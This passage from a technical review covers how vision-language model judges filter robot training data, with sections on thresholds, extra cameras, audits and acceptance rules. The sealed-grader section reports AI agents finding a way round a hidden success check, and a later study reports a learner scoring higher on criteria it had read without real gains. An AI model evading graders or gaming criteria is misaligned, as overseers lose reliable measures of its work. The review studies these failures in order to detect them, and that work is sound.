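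The table shows the true success rate at the end of training. With true labels, the policy reached 97.0%. These figures come from an earlier run than the comparison with shuffled labels, so the results for the ordinary verdict differ slightly between the two.

| Judge | Task and camera | Ordinary verdict | Strict threshold | Grasp check | Second camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, oblique | 85.6% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
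| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, oblique | 87.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, oblique | 84.6% | 95.4% | 91.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, low front | 75.6% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, oblique | 96.4% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, low front | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, low front | 91.4% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, low front | 95.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% |

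In the first three settings, the strict threshold raised success by about 11 points. The judge had accepted many hovers there but had usually scored them lower than real successes, so a higher threshold could separate the two.

The same rule rejected about two thirds of the staged successes when Qwen3-VL-8B judged stacking from the low front camera. Keeping out 95% of the worst kind of failure, cubes left behind the lower cube, required a threshold of 0.995. The rule controlled only that kind of failure, although this judge was also prone to accepting hovers. If the threshold removed a larger share of the successes than of the hovers, the accepted data could have become worse as well as smaller.

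Training on too few attempts harms the new policy even when every attempt is labelled correctly. Guan and colleagues estimated the probability of opening the gripper as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of accepted attempts at the goal and k is how many of them released the cube. If all of them did, 60 attempts give 98%, but 10 give only 92%, so the new policy would still hold on to the cube in about 8% of its attempts. A neural policy doesn't use this formula, but it also has less to learn from when few attempts pass.

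The grasp check probably failed in this setting for a similar reason. After releasing the cube, the robot sometimes backed away by only 2 cm, and from a low camera an open gripper that close may appear to be still holding the cube. The check would then reject real successes. It also has no obvious way to detect a failure in which the cube lies behind the lower one, because the gripper has already released it.

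The second camera avoided both problems. Its rule for choosing a view limited the loss of successes, unlike the threshold rule, and the new image could show what the original one hid, such as a cube behind the tray that is visibly outside it from the side. Final success was between 93.8% and 97.4% in all eight settings. The method requires another camera and a second question for each attempt that passes the first. In the setting where success rose from 75.6% to 94.0%, success was 4.8 points higher with the second camera than with the strict threshold, but the interval runs from −0.6 to 10.2, so the difference could be due to chance.

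Extra views don't always help. Navasardyan and colleagues' judge received three views at once and gave a single verdict, but it still wrongly concluded that grapes were in a box. Guan and colleagues required a separate "yes" for each image. Separate questions may work better because one misleading view can't outweigh the others, though neither study compared the two approaches.

### Asking a better question

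When Andrade and colleagues found that a judge could list the steps of a careful purchase but didn't apply them to an actual attempt, they split the judgement into two steps, a method they call self-grounded verification:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, but not the agent's actions. It writes down what doing the task well would normally involve.
2. The same model receives the full attempt together with its own notes, and gives a verdict.

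If the judge writes the criteria before seeing the attempt, the attempt can't influence them. A judge that has already seen an agent put the first search result in the basket can easily describe that as the right procedure. It is less likely to do so if it has just written that the agent should sort the products by price.

Across 14 judge configurations, the method raised the share of failures detected by 8 to 25 percentage points. In 13 of them, it also lowered the share of successes accepted, by 1 to 6 points. The last column of the table below applies these rates to a robot that succeeds in 30% of its attempts.

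| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures in the resulting training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 60% → 35% | 59% → 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 45% → 24% | 53% → 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 36% → 22% | 48% → 37% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 22% → 13% | 37% → 26% |

Leaving out some of the successful attempts may do no harm. When an agent bought the first search result and it happened to be the cheapest, the benchmark's script counted the attempt as a success, but the judge rejected it because the agent had never compared prices. Such an attempt is a poor example to imitate, like the lucky toss that landed a cup on the shelf.

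The model's own criteria also worked better than rules people had written for the websites. A judge using those rules accepted 83% of successes and detected 53% of failures, compared with 84% and 71% with self-grounded verification.

In the closest test by Andrade and colleagues, an agent read the verdict on its attempt, wrote notes about what to change and tried again, but they didn't fine-tune an agent on the attempts that passed. After three rounds, true verdicts raised success by up to 21 points and self-grounded verdicts by up to 10.4, while ordinary verdicts hardly helped. When a simulated arm had to hang a tool on a hook, it completed both steps in 16 of 50 trials with the new method, compared with 12 without a judge and 8 with the ordinary judge. These counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

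Good criteria can't make up for misreading the image, which Andrade and colleagues identify as a common cause of the remaining errors. In one recording that Navasardyan and colleagues examined, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the apple doesn't appear in any later image. The judge still wrote, in a verification step in its reasoning, that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl.

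Another option is to search automatically for a better wording of the judge's instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues, in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), used a few demonstrations to find a wording that makes the judge accept fewer failures while still accepting enough successes. The model needs no further training. On the can-placing task mentioned earlier, the new wording eliminated the false positives but made the judge reject almost a third of the successes.

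The trade benefited the policy, which used the judge's verdicts as rewards. The policy reached higher success rates with the optimised wording than with the original, under which it had struggled, particularly on the can task. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the method raised success by up to 40%.

Li and colleagues report that the drop in false positives was measured on clips of demonstrations, so it should be interpreted with some caution. The negative examples were presumably moments before the demonstrator had finished, which may be easier to recognise than the failures of a half-trained policy. The wording could still leave errors in situations that no demonstration contains, such as a can standing just outside its bin.

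### Collecting more evidence before the verdict

Sometimes the recording doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded, and changing the threshold or the question won't help. The robot can then look again or touch something. In the tray example, it could raise its arm a few centimetres after each attempt. If the cube comes up too, the gripper was still holding it.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Fly-by-Code*, tested this idea with a simulated flying robot that has an arm and a camera on its wrist. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 5 wrote a program for a task, ran it and decided whether to call the task complete or revise the program. In the new version, before deciding, the agent wrote and ran a second program solely to gather evidence. This program could fly the camera to a better viewpoint or test how an object responded to a push or a lift.

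In one attempt, the task program reported that it had put away both tools. The agent then flew the camera over the tools' destinations and the floor nearby, found both tools near floor level and rejected the report. In another attempt, the agent tested whether the robot could lift a 1.2 kg load. The robot couldn't, so the agent planned for loads of at most 1.1 kg.

The table covers 60 trials on six tasks. In the remaining trials, the agent reached the limit of ten revisions without declaring the task complete.

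| Evidence available to the agent | Correct declarations | False declarations | Declarations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program output and final images | 19 | 25 | 43.2% |
| The same, plus detailed records and images from the run | 29 | 19 | 60.4% |
| Evidence from a second program | 45 | 5 | 90.0% |

False declarations fell partly because the agent failed less often, but it also claimed success in a smaller share of the trials without a correct declaration (5 of 15, compared with 25 of 41). More footage of the original run wasn't enough on a task with an unknown weight limit. Agents that could freely inspect the full videos and logs succeeded in none of ten trials with Opus 5 and two of ten with GPT-6 Astra, while both models succeeded in all ten when they could run their own tests.

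The simulator recorded the outcome before the second program started and reset the scene afterwards, so the tests could neither complete the task nor spoil the next attempt. A real robot lacks that protection. Lifting the arm is harmless, but pushing a stack to test its stability may knock it over. Anyone using such tests to filter training data would also have to leave the test movements out of the recording, or the policy would learn to imitate them.

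Active checks take extra time, and they still depend on the robot's perception and on whether the camera can reach a useful viewpoint. Three of the five remaining false declarations came from a task in which the robot had to push boxes into line with a rack. Lee and colleagues ran all the tests in simulation and do not claim that unrestricted probing is safe on real hardware.

### Combining several judges

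Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. In the tray example, a judge accepts 90% of successes, 10% of obvious failures and 95% of hidden ones. Suppose three such judges make their mistakes independently on each attempt.

| Rule | Successes accepted | Obvious failures accepted | Hidden failures accepted | True success after one refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 10% | 95% | 65.8% |
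| Majority of three | 97% | 3% | 99% | 70.7% |
| All three must accept | 73% | 0.1% | 86% | 69.3% |

A majority vote makes the judges' most common verdict more likely, so it accepts nearly every hidden failure. Requiring all three judges to agree cubes each acceptance rate, which has the same effect as three rounds of selection by one judge. Obvious failures disappear at once, but the ratio of hidden failures to successes rises. A second refit under this rule would lower true success to 65.8%.

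Two of the judges could be replaced with one that uses a different camera and accepts only 20% of hidden failures, with the other rates unchanged. If both remaining judges must accept an attempt, true success reaches 91% after one refit. One judge without the blind spot helps more here than any number of judges that share it.

This fits the experiments. Votes by one model and votes by the three best judges in *FailBench* brought little or no improvement, and choosing a judge from another model family didn't remove the bias towards success. Guan and colleagues did get an improvement by adding a second camera, using the same model twice and changing only the image. A different model can also help if it detects what the first one misses, as Qwen3.8-27B did with the cube behind the tray.

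Extra models may also help write criteria. Andrade and colleagues found that criteria written by a weaker model could improve a stronger model's verdicts, and that several varied sets of criteria worked better than one.

### Weighting attempts instead of filtering them

A filter treats an attempt with a 55% chance of success the same as one with a 95% chance. Soft weighting replaces the verdict v in the training loss with a number between 0 and 1, such as the judge's estimated probability of success, so the doubtful attempt counts for less.

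Weighting attempts by the judge's estimated probability of success also gives clear failures some influence on training. If the judge gives 70 of them a probability of 5% each, together they count as much as 3.5 accepted attempts, whereas a filter would exclude them all. Weighting also does little about a blind spot, where the judge mistakes a kind of failure for success. Each kind of outcome now grows according to its average weight instead of its acceptance rate, so a missed failure with a score of 0.95 still counts almost in full.

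A yes-or-no filter can be seen as an extreme case of weighting. The derivation in *VLAW* starts from weights of the form exp(A/β), where A measures how much better an action turned out than expected and β controls how sharply the weights differ. If failures carry a very large penalty, their weights shrink to zero and only successful attempts remain.

Li and colleagues describe a real-robot test of soft weighting with a system called GVL. A vision-language model received the images of an attempt in shuffled order and estimated how far the task had progressed in each. These estimates set the weights for training a diffusion policy. Weighting helped on four of seven tasks and hurt on two, with ten trials per task. GVL's developers blame the harmful cases on a top-down camera that couldn't show progress clearly, so weighting, like filtering, seems to need informative images.

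### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a real success improves the next policy by B and an accepted failure sets it back by C. If an attempt has probability q of being a success, adding it helps on average when

q · B > (1 − q) · C, or equivalently q > C/(B + C).

If an accepted failure does as much harm as an accepted success does good, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.8, as in *VLAW*, makes sense if the failure does four times as much harm as the success does good. For a threshold of 0.995, it would have to do 199 times as much harm.

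This only works if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the attempts it scores at 80% are successes. Qwen3-VL-8B was not well calibrated, since it gave scores above 0.99 to more than one in twenty of the staged failures it was worst at. Chen calibrated RoboJev's outputs, but the model separated successes from failures less well on recordings from other laboratories and robots (AUROC 0.890) than on the familiar arm (0.993). A threshold chosen on that arm may therefore have different error rates elsewhere.

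Counting errors on labelled attempts avoids the problem. In the *VLAW* sample, the higher threshold excluded six more failures but also five more successes. It was therefore the better choice if a false positive does more than five-sixths as much harm as a lost success (6C > 5B).

B is large when successes are rare or use up robot time, and small when a world model can generate hundreds more. C is large when the accepted failures resemble one another, because the policy can then learn to repeat them. C is smaller in a system like SOAR, where the policy learns from images of states the robot actually reached.

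A strict check is most useful in the early rounds, because false positives make up more of the accepted data when the robot rarely succeeds. But it also rejects some real successes, and the early rounds have the fewest of these. With the error rates of *VLAW*'s higher threshold, a robot that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would get only four or five correctly accepted attempts from a batch of 100, along with about ten false positives. A designer may therefore need a much larger batch and an even stricter check before the first round of training.

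A judge that also stops attempts while they are running needs a separate threshold for stopping them. Li and colleagues cite a simulation study in which even a monitor that caught every failure instantly could raise only 2% to 3% false alarms before the unnecessary resets outweighed its benefit. A real monitor with 7.25% false alarms did worse than never intervening. A filter for training data can often reject a much larger share of successes and still be useful.

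Guan and colleagues' results suggest setting two limits instead of one. The first is the largest share of failures the judge may accept, measured separately for each known kind of failure, and the second is the smallest share of successes it must keep. When Qwen3-VL-8B judged stacking from the low front camera, no threshold could have rejected 95% of the attempts that left the cube behind the lower one and still accepted 75% of the staged successes. A designer who had set both limits would have known before training that this judge needed another camera.

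## Auditing the loop between rounds

Between rounds, a designer has to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one, whether the judge's labels are still reliable, and whether to run another round. Judged success alone isn't enough to answer these questions, because it rises both when the policy improves and when the policy learns to fail in ways the judge accepts.

### Correcting the judged success rate

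Someone who knows the judge's error rates can estimate true success from judged success. With p, T and F as before,

judged success = p · T + (1 − p) · F.

Solving for p gives the standard correction:

true success = (judged success − F) / (T − F).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The judge in the tray example starts with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3125. If its errors are random, it accepts 86.5% of attempts after three refits, and the formula correctly gives 94.1%. With hidden failures, it accepts 91.4%, and the formula gives

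(0.914 − 0.3125) / (0.9 − 0.3125) = 102%,

although only 69.3% of attempts succeed. An impossible result at least warns the designer that a rate has changed. After the first refit there is no such warning, since the formula gives a plausible 91% when the truth is 65.8%.

The designer therefore has to measure T and F again on the current policy's attempts. By the third refit, F has risen to 94.7%. The formula gives the right answer with that value, but T and F are now so close that a small error in measuring either one changes the estimate a lot. If the designer measured F as 93%, the estimate would drop from 69% to 52%.

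### A small audit

It is safer to check some of the verdicts directly. Let A be judged success, a the share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded, and r the share of rejected attempts that did. Then

true success = A · a + (1 − A) · r.

This formula doesn't divide by a small difference, so moderate errors in a and r have little effect on the result. In the example, it gives 0.914 · 0.68 + 0.086 · 0.81 ≈ 0.69.

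Suppose a person checks 50 randomly chosen accepted attempts after the third refit.

| | Random errors | Hidden failures |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 94.1% | 69.3% |
| Judged success | 86.5% | 91.4% |
| Corrected with the starting rates | 94.1% | 102% |
| Failures expected among 50 accepted attempts | 1 | 16 |

If the person finds 16 failures, the 95% interval for the share of failures among accepted attempts is 21% to 46%. This interval is too wide to track small changes between rounds, but it clearly separates the two cases. The audit would also show that the labels are barely improving, because failures made up 34% of the accepted attempts before training.

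An audit that finds no failures can still have missed some. If the true share of failures is q, the chance that n checks find none is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once q exceeds roughly 3/n. After fifty checks with no failures, the true share could still be about 6%, and ruling out a share above 1% takes about 300 such checks.

The person checking also needs better evidence than the judge had. The last camera image can mislead a human too, so the person should stand next to the robot, use another camera or raise the robot's arm.

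### Sampling by kind of failure

A random sample provides little information about rare failures. In Guan and colleagues' coverage-shift experiment, the policy trained on true successes produced 175 hovers in 10,000 attempts. A random audit of 200 attempts would contain three or four of them. Estimating the judge's acceptance rate for hovers to within 10 percentage points requires about 100 hovers, which would take more than 5,000 random attempts to collect.

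An easy measurement can help the designer choose which attempts to check. In the tray example, the robot's own sensors might show whether the fingers were still closed at the end, as they would be in about 32% of the accepted attempts. The designer could check 20 of those and 30 of the others. If all 20 closed-finger attempts were failures and none of the other 30 were, the overall share of failures would be between about 26% and 40%, a narrower range than 50 random checks give. The estimate has to weight each group by its share of all accepted attempts, because the designer deliberately checked a disproportionate number of closed-finger attempts.

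This works only for failures that someone has thought of, so part of the audit should stay random. Guan and colleagues also recommend keeping some staged scenes close to the physical limit of success, such as a cube held just below the tray's rim. They haven't tested which mix of checks finds the most errors for a given amount of labelling.

An auditor could also choose attempts that look unfamiliar. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to restock crisps in a supermarket and built a tool that measures how far the robot's current state is from the states in its training data. An auditor could use such a tool to find unusual movements, but because it compares the robot's own configurations, it would probably miss an ordinary movement that leaves the wrong packet on the shelf.

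For each kind of failure, an audit should report two rates:

accepted failures per attempt = failures per attempt × share of those failures accepted.

Training lowered the first rate for Guan and colleagues' hovers but raised the second to 50%. The first rate measures how much mislabelled data the hovers add. The second, the share of hovers that the judge accepts, matters if the failure becomes common again. If a worn gripper brought hovers back to their original 15.9% of attempts, accepted hovers would make up about 8% of all attempts, compared with 5% before training.

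### Grading that the learner cannot reach

An audit loses its value if the learner can adapt to it. In SEAR, the study in which a faulty success checker spread through an agent's memory, Wang and colleagues graded most simulated work with what they call a sealed judge. They divided each task's starting scenes into three groups. The agent practised freely on the first group. A separate grader tested its work on the second during development and returned the results. The grader used the third group only once, at the end, after the team had frozen the policy. It ran the policy with its own success test and ignored any success the policy reported.

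The separation was incomplete. In 1,533 of 1,743 runs on one set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 read the simulator's scene files, which describe the objects' shapes. The rules allowed this, but a physical robot has no such files. In a pilot, the team tried to hide the simulator's built-in success check, but two agents found another way to access it within one session. Wang and colleagues conclude that the only way to test such a barrier is to try to break it.

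They also repeated most simulated runs three times, because an agent can appear to have learned when it has only been lucky. For example, on tasks that an agent had failed completely in two runs without its library of saved code and notes, it had some success in 32.5% of further runs with the library. But even without the library, another run had some success 22.5% of the time, so the library accounts for only about 10 of the 32.5 percentage points.

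The starting scenes matter as much as the grader. On a real robot, practice ended on most tasks after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that point, yet only one of the resulting policies succeeded in all ten scenes set up by an operator, and two succeeded in only four each. The agents had arranged their own practice scenes and rarely created difficult ones. When Opus 5 practised pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of its 64 starting positions required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10.

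#### Showing the learner the success criteria

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, tested what happens when a learner can read the criteria it is judged by. GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. After every five attempts, a second agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, revised a library of skills and notes for GPT-6 Astra to use. In one version, the second agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, while in the other it also read the code of the success criteria and saw partial scores.

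On 16 of the 25 tasks, the criteria didn't match the instruction, usually because they included extra requirements. For one task, the criteria required the robot to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of presses on a red one, but this wasn't in the instruction. The team rewrote the criteria for these tasks to check only what was in the instruction, then judged the same 320 test attempts per library by both the old and new criteria.

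| What the learner saw | Success, original criteria | Success, rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 27.8% | 47.2% |
| Also the original criteria | 51.6% | 45.0% |

Reading the criteria nearly doubled the score on the original test but gave no advantage on the rewritten one. It also gave no advantage on the nine tasks whose criteria already matched the instruction (80.6% with the criteria, 83.3% without).

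The reverse experiment had a similar result. On ten tasks, libraries written by a learner that had read the new criteria scored 65.0% on those criteria and 13.5% on the original ones. The second score is low partly because the original criteria contained rules the learner had never seen.

The team wrote the new criteria itself, though it checked every changed verdict by hand and found no mistakes in the new verdicts. The study also changed a library rather than a policy's weights. But fine-tuning on accepted attempts could plausibly have a similar effect without showing the policy any criteria, because it trains the policy on whatever the judge accepts. A designer who audits such a policy therefore needs a test that was not used to choose its training data.

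### Keeping or rejecting a new version

A designer with a trustworthy test can use a simple rule to decide whether to keep a change. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real*, used such a rule for a language-model agent that controls a robot through a shared library of skills. They tested every proposed change to the skills or the agent's instructions with five simulated attempts at each of 22 tasks. A change passed if average success rose and no task lost more than one success out of five. The system then merged a selection of the changes that passed and tested the result again. If the merged version failed, the system kept the old one.

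On 220 separate test attempts, success rose from 28.6% after the first round to 95.0% after the fifteenth. The number of successes fell by one in rounds 6 and 14, even though the new versions had passed the loop's acceptance rule. The team didn't run the loop without this rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

Random variation can lead such rules to accept changes that don't help. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, ran the same simulated robot agent repeatedly without changing anything, and a task's outcome differed between two runs about 26% of the time. Their rule kept a change if it gained at least three successes over 72 attempts and did not increase the number of unsafe attempts. They estimate that a change with no effect meets the first condition about 28% of the time. If the agent proposes four such changes, the chance that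 at least one meets that condition is 73%.

Yang and Xu deliberately chose a lenient rule and drew their conclusions from separate tasks. Even on those tasks, with 99 paired attempts, they could reliably detect only gains of about 14 percentage points or more. By the same calculation, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 800 paired attempts.

A stricter rule can also reject good changes. If the attempts in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* varied as much, a change with no effect would lose two successes on at least one of the 22 tasks about 86% of the time. The rule would then reject most useless changes, but also many modest improvements.

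Keeping every change can be worse. Yang and Xu also tested a simpler agent that saved all its new lessons without checking them. Over four rounds, its successes on the separate tasks fell from 42 to 24 out of 99. In the third round, its score kept rising on the practice tasks but halved on the separate ones. The five runs of their later versions, which did check changes, ended with 60 to 84 successes. The simpler agent also lacked several other features, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the acceptance rule.

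#### A loop that passed its tests for 123 rounds

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop in which coding agents rewrote a simulated robot's skills so that it could put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The improvements kept passing their tests, but after 123 rounds the robot had never completed the task.

Some acceptance tests were too coarse. One required a change to fix 60% of the recorded failures of a certain type, but there were often only two recordings, so a change that fixed only one was rejected. Others were too permissive. When the old version already did well in new scenes, the new one didn't have to improve on it, and about two dozen changes were accepted after fixing only failures the agent had already seen. The results were also unreliable. When Wang repeated comparisons in which the old and new versions had differed,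 nearly half of the differences disappeared.

The tests also rarely reached the later steps of the task. For a change to one step, the effect on the whole task is

gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain at that step × chance of completing the rest.

If the robot gets as far as grasping in 10% of attempts and completes half of the attempts in which the grasp works, raising the grasp success rate by 20 percentage points adds only one point to the overall success rate. In most test scenes, the robot never tries to grasp. One change to grasping passed repeated comparisons in new scenes, but the robot completed no tasks in the next five rounds.

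Wang recommends repeating every test that shows an apparent difference, starting some tests from the step that changed, and keeping a set of scenes that is never used to choose changes. Wang hasn't tested these recommendations in a second experiment.

All three systems change code, skills or written instructions, not the models' weights. The statistical problems are the same for a fine-tuned policy, because the designer still has to compare two success rates. But a designer can discard a faulty skill and keep the rest, whereas fine-tuning mixes the effects of all the accepted attempts in the same weights. Dong and colleagues found that few systems that retrain a robot policy test the new one before keeping it.

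### Anchors against drift

An acceptance rule that compares each version only with the previous one can let through a series of small losses. Designers can guard against this by comparing every round with something the loop didn't produce.

#### Human demonstrations

The simplest safeguard is to keep the original demonstrations in the training data. *π∗0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, does this in a method called RECAP. Each round trains on the demonstrations and all the robot's attempts so far, including failures. A second network, the value function, estimates how far the robot is from success. RECAP uses these estimates to label each action "positive" if it is better than a set threshold and "negative" if it is worse. Corrections by a human operator are automatically labelled positive. The policy receives the label as extra text during training, and at test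 time the label is always "positive".

Demonstrations lose influence as the robot's own data accumulate. If a designer starts with 1,000 demonstrations and adds 1,000 attempts per round, demonstrations make up half of the data after one round and a sixth after five. Sala Sisó and colleagues used an adapted version of RECAP that kept the demonstrations, but they report that repeated refinement began to degrade performance as the robot's own attempts came to dominate the data.

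A designer could prevent this dilution by reserving a fixed share of every training batch for demonstrations. In the image-classification experiments described earlier, reserving part of each batch for true labels greatly reduced the error when such labels were scarce. Neither robot study shows what share would be enough for a policy.

#### The original checkpoint

RECAP also restarts the policy and the value function from their pretrained weights each round, instead of continuing from the previous round's weights. Sala Sisó and colleagues adopted this to stop errors from building up in the weights, but their loop still began to degrade, so restarting isn't a complete safeguard.

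The main advantage of restarting training, rather than continuing from the previous weights, may be that it makes corrections effective. If an audit finds a false positive and the designer deletes it, the restarted policy never trains on it, whereas a policy that continues from the previous weights has already learned from it. A restart doesn't remove mislabelled attempts itself, so any that aren't deleted stay in the dataset and the next policy trains on them again. Even a deleted mistake has some indirect influence in both cases, because earlier policies that trained on it produced some of the later attempts.

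#### Audited failures

Each audit produces correctly labelled failures from the current policy, which are useful for updating the judge. RECAP retrains its value function every round on all the attempts collected so far, each labelled a success or failure. Because these labels come with the attempts rather than from the value function's own predictions, retraining avoids the feedback that leads to confirmation bias.

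RoboCoEvo provides the clearest evidence from robots that a judge needs such updates. Its failure detectors did much worse on a new policy's failures until the team revised them, though that comparison doesn't show how much the revision improved the policy. A designer who trains a judge on audited failures also needs a fresh sample to measure its error rates, because the judge may have memorised the failures it was trained on.

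#### Rolling back

If a new version turns out to be worse, the designer can restore an earlier one. Huang and colleagues' loop did this automatically whenever a batch of five attempts had at least two fewer successes than the best batch so far.

The best batch may have been lucky, though. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of its attempts and happens to get five out of five. If the attempts are independent, a new policy that is just as good will get three or fewer 66% of the time, and the rule will reject it. Testing both policies again on the same new scenes would be fairer.

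In a loop that trains weights, the designer has to restore the earlier data and judge along with the old policy. If the bad batch stays in the dataset, the next round will train on it again, and a judge trained on that batch may accept the same failures. The systems described above that roll back automatically all change code or text, so they provide no direct evidence of how well automatic rollback works for a fine-tuned policy.

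### Deciding whether to continue

In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an agent hands parts of each simulated task to a policy that is retrained on the system's own selected attempts. A second round of retraining reduced the time and model costs per attempt by a further 18% to 27%, while success stayed above 98%. A second round can therefore be useful without doing harm, but the agent may have made up for some of the policy's mistakes.

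A fall in success can be a poor signal to stop, because it may be too small to detect. In the tray example, true success falls from 69.8% to 69.3% between the second and third refits. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 130,000 attempts with each policy.

An audit is more informative if it compares accepted attempts with rejected ones. Selection raises the success rate only if accepted attempts succeed more often than rejected ones. After the third refit, 68% of accepted attempts are real successes, compared with 81% of rejected ones, so another round with the same judge would make the policy worse. Checking about 180 attempts of each kind would be enough to detect this gap reliably. The robot would need to make about 2,100 attempts to produce 180 rejections, but a person would have to check only 360 attempts.
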